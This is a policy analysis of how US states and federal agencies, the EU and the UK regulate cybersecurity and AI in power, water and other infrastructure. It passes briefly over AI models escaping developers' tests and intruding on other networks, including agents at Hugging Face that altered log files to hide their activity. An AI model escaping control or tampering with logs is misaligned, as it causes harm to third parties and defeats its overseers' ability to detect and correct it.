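CISA's incident reporting rule has been delayed, but it has survived a change of president because Congress ordered CISA to issue one. President Trump could slow or narrow the rule, but he could not lawfully cancel it. Biden's proposed rule on reporting large AI training runs depended on an executive order, and it lapsed when Trump revoked that order.

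### How the power industry writes its own binding rules

In 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Congress responded in 2005 by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act, making reliability standards mandatory for the high-voltage grid. An industry-backed organization drafts the standards, and a regulator makes the final decision on them.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit, assembles a team of mostly industry specialists to draft a standard. Utilities and other interested groups comment and vote on the draft, which normally needs a two-thirds majority, with votes weighted so that no single type of company can dominate. NERC's board then sends the standard to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), an independent agency, which can approve it or send it back. FERC can order NERC to address a problem,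 but it cannot write the standard itself.

Once FERC approves a standard, a violation can bring a penalty of more than $1 million a day. In 2019 NERC reported a $10 million settlement with a utility over 127 violations of the cybersecurity standards. The companies subject to these penalties help write the standards, which makes the standards more practical but also gives the industry many chances to weaken them.

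The process is also slow. In January 2023 FERC ordered NERC to write a standard for detecting unusual activity inside control networks, where an intruder who gets past the outer defenses might otherwise move unnoticed. FERC approved the standard in June 2025. Utilities have until 2028 to comply at their control centers and until 2030 at other sites. An AI agent can break into a network in hours, so several years is an uncomfortably long time to wait for a defense against a known weakness.

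Under an earlier standard, utilities reported only incidents that had disrupted important grid functions, and they reported none in 2015 or 2016. FERC concluded that this threshold understated the threat. Since 2021, operators of the more important control systems have had to report attempted break-ins by the end of the next day and successful ones within an hour. CISA's proposed rule would exclude failed attempts and so may repeat the earlier mistake, though CISA has less choice than FERC did because the statute requires an actual effect.

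Section 215 does not cover the local lines that carry electricity to homes, which are mainly the states' responsibility. An attack confined to a city's distribution network could therefore leave thousands of people without power without any utility having violated a NERC standard.

### The water memorandum

The water sector has no equivalent of NERC or FERC. In March 2023 the EPA tried to fill this gap through the inspections that states already carry out at water systems, usually every three to five years. EPA rules require inspectors to review a system's equipment and operation. The EPA reasoned that equipment includes the computers that run pumps and treatment, so inspectors must check cybersecurity and require the water system to fix any serious weakness.

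The EPA's reading of the word "equipment" was sensible, since a hacked controller can make drinking water unsafe just as a broken one can. But the EPA called its memorandum an interpretation of existing duties, which an agency may issue without taking public comment. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued that April, and two water industry associations joined them. They argued that the memorandum created a new duty and so required the full rulemaking procedure, including public comment. They also pointed out that Congress had chosen a different approach to water cybersecurity in 2018, when it required larger systems to conduct self-assessments.

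A federal appeals court suspended the memorandum in July 2023, and the EPA withdrew it in October, before the court had decided whether it was legal. The procedural objection was strong, because the memorandum would have given state inspectors new duties and made water systems pay for repairs. It remains unsettled whether the EPA could have achieved the same result through a proper rule.

The EPA still had the 2018 law, but in May 2024 it reported that more than 70 percent of the systems it had inspected since the previous September were violating that law's basic requirements, and that some had never changed their default passwords. The statutory duty had not been enough to make small utilities comply. The American Water Works Association, one of the groups that fought the memorandum, has since supported a bill to create a body like NERC for water, with the EPA approving its standards.

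### When an agency stretches an old statute to cover AI

Agencies that want to regulate AI under older laws now face more skeptical courts. Under the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find an agency's expertise persuasive.

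During the oral argument, Justice Elena Kagan gave AI as an example of a subject on which Congress would inevitably leave gaps. She doubted that Congress would want courts, rather than experts, to fill them. The majority answered that Congress can still give an agency discretion, for instance by telling it to define a term. A judge then checks whether the agency has stayed within the limits Congress set and explained itself properly.

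The major questions doctrine is another obstacle. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency claiming power over a matter of vast economic and political significance needs clear authorization from Congress. The EPA had used a seldom-used provision of the Clean Air Act to push power companies away from coal, and the Court ruled that the provision did not clearly authorize so large a change.

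These rulings affect the three infrastructure laws very differently:

- **Incident reporting:** CISA is on firm ground when it defines a reportable incident, because Congress expressly told it to. It would be on weaker ground if it used that power to make operators install particular defenses.
- **The grid:** Section 215 mentions cybersecurity by name and also covers the unexpected failure of parts of the system. FERC could therefore defend a standard for AI that helps run the high-voltage grid, whether the danger was an intruder or a malfunction.
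- **Water:** The EPA would have to persuade a judge that "equipment" and "operation" extend to testing AI software. A narrow rule about AI that doses chlorine might survive. A rule requiring federal approval for every AI product that a utility buys probably would not.

Biden's rule on training runs would have been more vulnerable to the loss of judicial deference than to the major questions doctrine. The Commerce Department could no longer have counted on courts to accept its argument that the Defense Production Act of 1950 allowed it to require quarterly safety reports on AI. But courts probably would not have treated the rule as a major question, because it would have cost a few rich companies very little. They would be much more likely to apply the doctrine to a mandatory license for every frontier model based on the same law.

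### A law that keeps running out

Even a clear statute does not help after it expires. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share cyber threat information with the government and with one another. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that Congress consulted industry and others about the need for legal protection before passing the act. The act limits companies' liability and regulatory enforcement against them, protects them from some antitrust claims, and exempts what they share from public records requests.

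Congress gave the act a ten-year life and let it lapse on September 30, 2025. Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025) warned of added legal uncertainty for companies that kept sharing information. Six weeks later Congress revived the act until January 30, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), which told its clients to prepare for another lapse. The act then lapsed again until February 3, when Trump signed a spending law that extended it to the end of September. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* notes that this extension applies retroactively from the original expiry date.

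A power company that had warned a competitor about an AI-written phishing campaign in October 2025 therefore eventually received legal protection, but its lawyers could not have known it would when they had to decide whether to send the warning.

The act now runs until December 11, 2026, under a stopgap funding bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to use the annual defense bill to extend it through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The White House has also sought a ten-year renewal. Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long-term version include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck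 in Senate stalemate*).

The law's expiry date has mainly given opponents leverage, and Congress has kept renewing the old text without updating it. An expiry date does force Congress to look at a law again, which is useful when the technology has changed as much as it has since 2015.

An expired law can also weaken a rule that relies on it. CIRCIA has no expiry date, but CISA's reporting proposal identifies high-risk chemical plants by reference to a federal security program that Congress had allowed to lapse in July 2023, eight months before CISA published the proposal.

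### Which AI incidents operators would have to report

CISA proposed to judge incidents only by the damage they cause, however novel or sophisticated the attacker's methods, so an attack by an AI agent would be reportable on the same terms as one by a person. The grid's reporting rules include NERC's standards and a Department of Energy form for major power disturbances, whatever their cause.

| Event | CISA's proposed rule | Grid rules |
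|---|---|---|
| Attackers use AI to shut down an operator's control system | The operator reports within 72 hours | The utility reports within an hour if it is one of the more important systems |
| An AI agent tries to break into a control center and fails | No report | The utility reports by the end of the next day |
| A model escapes from its developer's test and disrupts an operator | The operator reports, but the developer probably does not | The utility reports, but the developer does not |
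| An operator's own AI misreads a sensor and cuts off service | Probably no report | The utility reports if the loss of power is large enough |
| AI finds a serious flaw that nobody has exploited | No report | No report |

The proposed rule treats malfunctions differently from attacks because it defines a cyber incident as something that happens "without lawful authority." A water company that lets AI run its pumps has authorized the system, even if the system later malfunctions. CISA would therefore learn about a day-long pump shutdown caused by a criminal but not one caused by a faulty model, even though other utilities might be using the same model.

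The proposal also excludes authorized security tests. If a cloud company hired a firm to attack its systems with AI, and the test accidentally disabled software that a hospital needed, neither the cloud company nor the hospital would have to report the outage to CISA. The exclusion would not apply if the model went beyond the test and entered an unrelated organization's network, because that organization had not requested the test.

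Even when operators report an incident, CISA may not find out that AI was involved. The operator would have to describe the attacker's tactics, but can rarely tell from a pump controller's records whether a person or an AI model sent the commands. The model's developer might be able to tell from its own logs.

The rule would probably cover large AI developers, because it includes companies that knowingly supply information technology to the federal government. But they would have to report only incidents they experienced themselves. After the July intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI would have had to report only if the escape had also substantially damaged OpenAI's own systems or operations.

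CISA could not easily add a duty to report escaped models at this stage. Courts expect a final rule to be a logical outgrowth of the proposal, so that people have a fair chance to comment, and CISA wrote this proposal more than two years before the escapes. It would probably need to publish a new proposal, and Congress might first have to amend CIRCIA, which puts the duty to report on the organization that suffers an incident, not the one whose model caused it.

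## State AI laws and the president's attempt to displace them

CISA's reporting rule would probably not make an AI developer report a model that escaped and damaged someone else's systems. California, New York and Illinois have begun to fill that gap with laws that require large developers to report serious incidents involving their own models. Montana instead regulates operators who let AI control critical infrastructure. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws and to withhold money from states with "onerous" ones. A year later, the laws in all four states still stood.

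### What California, New York and Illinois require of developers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025. It was the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Its definition of catastrophic risk is similar to the one later used in the FRONTIER Act, with the same thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage.

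Large developers must publish a plan for managing such risks and update it every year. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. The California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts those reports from the state's public records law.

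California's law would do little for a small water company if an escaped model stopped its pumps for a day, because most of the reportable incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is an incident in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. That category might cover an intrusion like the one by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, because those agents altered log files. Even then, California would not have to warn the water company.

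New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The shorter deadline matters because a report that arrives after two weeks is useful mainly for working out what went wrong. The developer must report once it reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. The act also creates an office, housed in the state's financial regulator and funded by fees on developers, that can write further rules.

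Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act only after legislators agreed to weaken it. The original bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The final version lowered those limits to $1 million and $3 million. It also omits outside audits and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

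Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway, et al., 2026) identifies it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers.

| State law | Signed | In force | Outside audits | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | September 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | None | $1 million per violation |
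| New York, RAISE Act | December 19, 2025, with amendments in 2026 | January 1, 2027 | None | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | July 6, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Every year from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The Illinois law sets detailed rules for auditors' competence, their conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The White House accord of September 2026 left these matters to the companies. But the auditor checks whether a developer has complied with its own standards, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). A developer that promised little could therefore pass easily.

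### Montana's rule for AI that runs infrastructure

Montana's Right to Compute Act came first, in April 2025, and is the only one of the four laws that directly regulates infrastructure operators. Its main purpose is to limit government restrictions on computing. Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) requires anyone who deploys such a system to control all or part of a critical infrastructure facility to develop a reasonable risk management policy that takes into account recognized guidance, such as NIST's voluntary risk framework.

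The duty applies "after deploying the system," so a water company could let AI run its pumps first and write the policy later. The original bill was much stricter and would have required operators to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, but legislators removed that requirement. A working manual override would protect the company's customers more reliably than a policy document, though installing and testing it would cost more.

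### What Executive Order 14365 tells agencies to do

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). In it, he complained of "50 different regulatory regimes" and called for a "minimally burdensome national standard." He directed agencies to act against the most burdensome state laws until Congress passed one.

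| Instruction | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The attorney general forms a task force to sue states | January 10, 2026 | Pam Bondi, then attorney general, formed it on January 9 |
| Commerce publishes a list of onerous state AI laws | March 11 | Commerce missed the deadline and had published no list by April 24 |
| Commerce sets conditions on leftover broadband money | March 11 | States were still waiting for full rules on September 30 |
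| The FTC explains when federal law overrides state rules on AI outputs | March 11 | The FTC proposed a statement on July 1 |
| The Federal Communications Commission considers a national disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after Commerce publishes its list | The period cannot begin without the list |
| White House advisers draft legislation | None | The White House released a framework on March 20 |

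The order also directed every agency to consider attaching conditions to its discretionary grants. A state that already had a law conflicting with the order might have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce that law while it received the grant.

The order's exceptions cover child safety, data centers and computing infrastructure, and state governments' own purchase and use of AI. These exceptions limit only what the president's advisers may ask Congress to preempt. They do not stop the Justice Department from suing over a state law on one of those subjects. No exception covers AI that controls power stations or waterworks. Montana's law seems an unlikely target because its purpose is close to the president's own, but the order would not protect a stricter version in another state.

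### Why an order cannot cancel a state law

The Constitution ranks itself, treaties and the statutes Congress passes above state law. An agency's regulation can also override state law if Congress gave the agency the power to issue it, but an executive order with no such basis cannot. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that President George W. Bush could not use a memorandum to make Texas courts follow an international court's judgment.

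State AI laws remain enforceable until a court blocks them or Congress preempts them, as ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) advised companies a week after Trump signed the order. The order tries to displace these laws through lawsuits, agency statements and federal funding.

One argument for the lawsuits is that state laws interfere with interstate commerce. Courts strike down state laws that favor local businesses, but California's law treats developers in San Francisco and Texas alike. In 2023 the Supreme Court also upheld a California law on pork that mostly affected farms in other states. New York's legislators further reduced their act's legal risk by limiting it to models developed or operated in New York.

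The order also directs the task force to argue that existing federal regulations preempt state laws. But hardly any federal regulations on frontier models could do so. Trump revoked Biden's reporting scheme, and the testing system he created in 2026 is voluntary, so a developer can obey California's law without breaking a federal rule. The administration's preference for light regulation has weakened its case against the states.

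A free speech challenge may be the more serious threat to the frontier laws. The order directs Commerce to identify laws that force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and the California, New York and Illinois laws all rely on disclosure. States can reply that companies in many industries must report accidents and safety plans. In the closest test so far, a federal court refused to block a separate California law on disclosing training data, and xAI has appealed, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

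The FTC's theory is narrower. Its proposed statement describes a law like Colorado's AI Act, which dealt with discrimination by algorithms, as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme." The commission reasons that a state cannot make a model give false answers when federal law prohibits deception. That reasoning would not apply to a duty to report an escaped model, because reporting does not change the model's answers. A policy statement is also not binding, and after *Loper Bright*, judges would decide for themselves whether the FTC Act preempts such laws.

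### Lawsuits without a ruling on the main question

In April 2026, the Justice Department joined a case against a state AI law for the first time, supporting xAI's challenge to Colorado's act. It argued that the act violated equal protection because it required companies to prevent their products from unintentionally affecting people differently by race or sex, but exempted some efforts to promote diversity. Colorado agreed not to enforce the act against xAI until the court ruled on a request to block it.

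That ruling never came. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported that Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement for the act on May 14. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) pointed out that the FTC's July proposal therefore criticized a law Colorado had already repealed. Colorado had amended the act before the lawsuits began, so the lawsuits may not explain the change.

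In August the Justice Department backed xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Each violation can cost $500,000. On September 4 a judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. He did not discuss whether xAI's legal claims were likely to succeed (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*), and the company appealed the same day.

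Neither case involved the frontier laws in California, New York or Illinois, and neither has settled how far a state may regulate AI. Political pressure has been more effective in at least one state. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, withdrew a bill on safety plans and incident reports earlier in 2026 after the White House called it unfixable. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he plans to bring it back.

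### The broadband money

The main funding threat concerns the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, a $42.45 billion fund Congress created in 2021 to extend fast internet service. The order would bar states with listed AI laws from receiving "non-deployment" funds, the money left after states have paid for new connections. The bar applies only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law," and because Congress wrote the program's rules, an agency cannot add whatever conditions it likes.

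About $20 billion was still on hold on June 30, when the head of the Commerce agency that runs the program promised guidance "this summer" (Roll Call, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026). In September the agency opened some of the money to new bids for homes and businesses that earlier rounds had missed, but left other uses for a later notice (Neenan, *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*, 2026). Senators were still asking for the rest of the rules at the end of the month (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

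The wait has affected states whether or not they regulate AI, so it is a poor way to single out the ones that do. Communications is also a critical infrastructure sector, so if the administration carried out its threat, it would withhold money from one such sector to discourage laws that might protect others.

The order has not stopped states from legislating. *AI Regulation in 2026* (Niparko, 2026) cites National Conference of State Legislatures figures showing that states enacted 280 AI-related laws in 2026 out of 1,539 bills. S&P Global reported that a tracking firm counted 145 new laws in 2025. The two counts may use different definitions, but they don't suggest that states are legislating less.

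### The case for one national rule

A developer usually trains one frontier model for the whole country, so the strictest large state can set the rules for everyone. Trump said that "the most restrictive state of all will be the one that rules" (quoted in Morrison Foerster, 2025). Two House Republicans, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, complained to the Commerce Department that the RAISE Act could make New York a "de facto national regulator." Ohio voters do not elect New York's legislators, but the laws those legislators pass could affect the models that Ohio's hospitals use.

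Conflicting duties can also be expensive. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, cited online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal data they could use to do it. He warned that small businesses might withdraw from some states, Keith reported.

The argument is particularly strong for infrastructure. The high-voltage grid crosses state lines, and utilities in 30 states might rely on the same model. If the model failed, a federal agency could warn all of them at once, while a report to California's emergency office might never reach a power company in Georgia. Federal testers also have classified information about foreign attackers that state officials usually lack.

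The existing state laws on frontier AI are a weak example of a costly patchwork. Illinois and New York modeled theirs largely on California's, so a developer can satisfy several requirements with the same safety plan. The heaviest duties apply only to very large companies, which undercuts the order's complaint that state laws burden start-ups. New York's new office can also accept a federal standard for incident reports in place of the state's own, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) argues that the three states have already created "essentially a national framework." That may reassure developers about costs, but it also supports the complaint that a few states are governing the rest.

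### The case against removing state laws first

Two weeks before Trump signed the order, Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, and 80 House colleagues wrote to the leaders of both chambers to oppose both the order and a plan to add a moratorium on state AI laws to the annual defense bill (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025). They objected mainly to removing state protections while no "meaningful federal alternative" existed. They also argued that tying broadband money to AI policy would punish communities and delay projects that Congress had already funded.

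The members pointed out that the Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove an earlier moratorium from a budget bill. That vote is good evidence that senators did not want to leave a regulatory gap, but they might still accept preemption as part of a strong federal law. Much of the letter concerned deepfakes, scams and chatbots that harm children, which have little to do with power or water. The letter's best example for frontier AI was California's law, which Anthropic had endorsed and OpenAI and Meta had praised. Support from companies that must obey the law makes it harder to argue that such rules cripple innovation.

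States can also act sooner. California's reporting duty took effect about three months after Newsom signed it, while in November 2026 operators were still waiting for the federal rule that Congress ordered in 2022. A state's mistake also does less damage than a federal one, and other states can learn from it. That advantage is smaller for frontier models, since every state is regulating the same few companies.

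Some opponents of broad preemption would still have the federal government handle the largest risks. Fiefia wants states to keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud but thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. California, New York and Illinois now regulate those catastrophic risks, so his proposal would eventually replace much of their work. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, prefers a federal law that matches the strongest state protections and leaves courts to resolve direct conflicts.

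Lori Trahan signed Matsui's letter and introduced the FRONTIER Act eight months later. The two positions are compatible because her bill would replace the state duties it preempts with federal ones. Her revision would keep stronger state laws, but someone would still have to decide which laws are stronger, for example whether a report to New York within 72 hours protects the public better than a different report to the federal government.

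## How the European Union and the United Kingdom divide the work

The European Union has passed a single AI law for all 27 member countries. The AI Act binds companies directly and lists the uses of AI in critical infrastructure that lawmakers consider high-risk, but the duties for those uses will not apply until December 2027. The United Kingdom has no general AI law. Its government is updating the cybersecurity rules for infrastructure and is asking Parliament for the power to give companies orders on national security grounds.

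### Which infrastructure AI counts as high-risk

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. The infrastructure entry covers AI meant to serve as a "safety component" in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The entry is much narrower than the American list of 16 sectors. It leaves out banks and hospitals, though other parts of the act cover some of their AI, such as credit scoring and medical devices.

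A safety component performs a safety function, or would endanger people or property if it failed. A network company might use AI to balance its gas or electricity supply. Gas pressure must stay within safe limits, and electricity generation must match demand from second to second, or equipment starts to shut down. How the act treats the AI depends on exactly what the AI does.

| What the AI does | High-risk? | Reason |
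|---|---|---|
| Cuts or reroutes supply when pressure or frequency becomes unsafe | Yes | It performs a safety function |
| Balances the network from minute to minute | Probably | Its failure could endanger people, but the act's preamble leaves room for doubt |
| Forecasts tomorrow's demand for a human planner | Probably not | A person makes the decision |
| Only looks for hackers | No | The preamble excludes tools used solely for cybersecurity |

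The second system's status is in doubt because the preamble describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure but that the infrastructure can function without. A company could argue that its network cannot function without the balancing system, so the system isn't a safety component. That reading would put an alarm under stricter rules than the AI that runs the network. A regulator could answer that the only test in the binding definition is whether a failure would endanger people. The European Commission, the EU's executive, was supposed to clarify such cases in guidelines by February 2026 but missed the deadline.

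### What the provider and the network company must do

If the balancing system is high-risk, the act divides the duties between its provider, which develops it, and its deployer, the network company that uses it.

| Stage | Provider | Network company |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Assess and reduce the risks, check the training data, write technical documents and instructions, and build in logs, human control and protection against hackers | Choose trained staff to oversee the system |
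| During use | Monitor how the system performs and correct faults | Follow the instructions, watch for problems and keep the logs for at least six months |
| After a serious incident | Report it to the national regulator, within two days if it seriously and irreversibly disrupts infrastructure | Tell the provider immediately, then the regulator |

A company that breaks these duties could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. But the provider of an infrastructure system may certify its own compliance without an outside auditor.

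A network company can also become a provider. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) lists three ways this can happen: selling another company's system under its own name, substantially modifying the system, or repurposing it for a high-risk use. An operator that bought a general-purpose AI agent to write reports and then connected it to gas valves would take on the provider's duties. These include writing the technical documents, which the operator might struggle to do for a model it did not build.

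### What lawmakers left to others

The EU has two lawmaking bodies, the elected European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the national governments vote. They wrote the duties in the AI Act in general terms. For example, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the act gives no figure for a system that controls gas pressure.

Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are supposed to supply the technical detail. A company that follows one of their standards is presumed to comply with the law, provided the EU has officially published that standard. Industry specialists draft much of the text, as they do for the American grid's standards.

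The Commission interprets the act through guidelines and can add new high-risk uses within the eight areas, though Parliament or the Council can veto an addition. National regulators inspect companies, order them to correct faults and impose fines. The same balancing system could therefore face a well-staffed regulator in one country and a weak one in another, even though the law is identical.

### From the 2021 proposal to the 2027 start date

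| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| July 12, 2024 | The EU publishes the final law |
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI take effect |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models begin |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes to postpone the high-risk duties |
| June 2026 | Parliament and the Council approve the postponement |
| August 2, 2026 | Most remaining provisions take effect, but not the high-risk duties originally due that day |
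| December 2, 2027 | Duties begin for Annex III systems, including those in infrastructure |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as machinery |

More than six and a half years will have passed between the proposal and the first binding high-risk duty for infrastructure operators. Postponing the duties required legislation, because the Commission could propose a delay but could not suspend them alone. In the United States, by contrast, President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI with one line.

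The main argument for delay was that the standards were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. Some countries had also been slow to set up their regulators. Without the delay, a small gas company would have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy meant and perhaps pay to redo the work later. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on the June vote, presented the changes as a way to help companies while keeping the law's main provisions.

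The duties on risk management, data and human oversight stayed the same, as Mills noted in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) objects to this because she considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real," since companies will face the same burden 16 months later.

Others worry that the 16-month delay will leave more systems exempt at a time when utilities are adopting AI quickly. The act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A balancing system that a private company installs in November 2027 could therefore run for years without meeting the new requirements. The delay also gives standards bodies that missed two deadlines less reason to meet a third.

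The case for waiting is convincing for duties that need technical measurements, such as accuracy. It is weaker for the duty to let trained staff override the system, because a company could meet that duty without a European standard. Lawmakers could have postponed the duties that need measurements and kept the override duty on schedule.

In the meantime, a separate EU cybersecurity law, NIS2, requires larger energy and water companies to manage their cyber risks and give a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. That law helps if a hacker attacks the balancing system, but less if the AI makes a bad decision without being attacked.

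### Duties on the most powerful models

The postponement did not affect the act's duties on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk," meaning a danger of large-scale harm across the EU, if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. These duties can protect a power company that never bought the model, because they cover the danger that someone else uses it to attack the grid. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. Developers can show how they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, but according to the European Parliament's timeline, the code does not create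 the legal presumption of compliance that a formal standard would. The Commission had not requested a standard for these models by October. It is less clear how far the duties apply to a model that escapes from a test before its developer has released it in Europe.

### Britain's cybersecurity bill

Britain's Network and Information Systems Regulations date from 2018 and implemented an EU law. They cover operators in energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure. In July 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that they were still the country's only cybersecurity law spanning several sectors, according to Westminster Brief. When Britain left the EU, ministers lost the power they had used to update such rules. The science and technology department's memorandum, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, argues that the country's defenses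 weakened as a result. In 2024 a ransomware attack on a supplier to the National Health Service caused more than 11,000 appointments and procedures to be postponed.

The UK government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on November 12, 2025. It would extend the rules to most large data centers, to many companies that manage other organizations' computer systems, and to companies that remotely control 300 megawatts or more of household and other consumer appliances. Regulators could also designate a company as a "critical supplier" if an attack on it could seriously disrupt essential services. An AI developer whose model ran the pumps at many water companies might qualify.

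A company would have to notify its regulator within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and send a full report within 72 hours, with copies to the National Cyber Security Centre. The duty would cover a successful break-in that could cause disruption later, while CISA's proposed rule in the United States generally covers only incidents that have had actual effects. Data centers and technology suppliers would also have to warn customers probably harmed by the incident, so a water company would not depend on the regulator to tell it.

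The bill is not yet law. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported that the House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24 and that the Lords would return to the bill on December 7. After the two houses agree, ministers must still bring most of it into force through further regulations. The law firm Pinsent Masons said over the summer that the planned implementation period already ran into 2029, and warned that Prime Minister Andy Burnham's reorganization of departments could delay it further.

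### Ministers' orders and Parliament's controls

The bill would let a minister direct a regulated company to act against a threat to national security, if the order is necessary and proportionate. For instance, the minister could tell an electricity company to disconnect an AI agent that hackers had taken over. A company that refused could be fined up to £17 million or 10 percent of its revenue, whichever is higher. During the Commons debate in February, the government said it could use the power regardless of who was causing the threat, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026).

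In August 2026 the government proposed a second power, aimed at risky suppliers. The House of Lords' *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) contains the text, which would let a minister forbid an infrastructure company to use a particular product, or make the company remove it, before any attack took place. The product could be an AI model from a supplier the government distrusted.

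Parliament would have more control over the general rules than over individual orders.

| What ministers want to do | Parliament's control |
|---|---|
| Regulate a new kind of essential service or impose new security duties | Both houses must approve a draft first |
| Change procedural details | The change stands unless either house rejects it |
| Add companies that ministers can direct, in an emergency | Both houses vote after the regulations take effect |
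| Give one company a direction | No vote |

The August proposal would require ministers to publish a notice of each direction about suppliers and an annual report, according to *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), a memorandum from DCMS, the department that took over the bill. A minister would also have to consult the company and its supplier and give reasons. These are better protections than Anthropic had when the US Commerce Department restricted its models in June. But the minister could skip the consultation, withhold the reasons and order the company to keep silent if national security required it, and ministers are likely to invoke national security for the most controversial directions.

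DSIT defends the wide power to make regulations by arguing that waiting for a new act of Parliament each time threats change could be dangerous. In TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 29*, a record of the Commons debate, the minister denied that the power was a "carte blanche." The Lords worried about a narrower power, which would let ministers use regulations to change the consultation and parliamentary scrutiny requirements for their own codes of practice. Lord Clement-Jones proposed deleting it, as the Lords committee that reviews such powers had recommended. Both houses would have to approve any change, but a government with a large Commons majority can usually count on the Commons to do so.

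### Adding AI incidents to the bill

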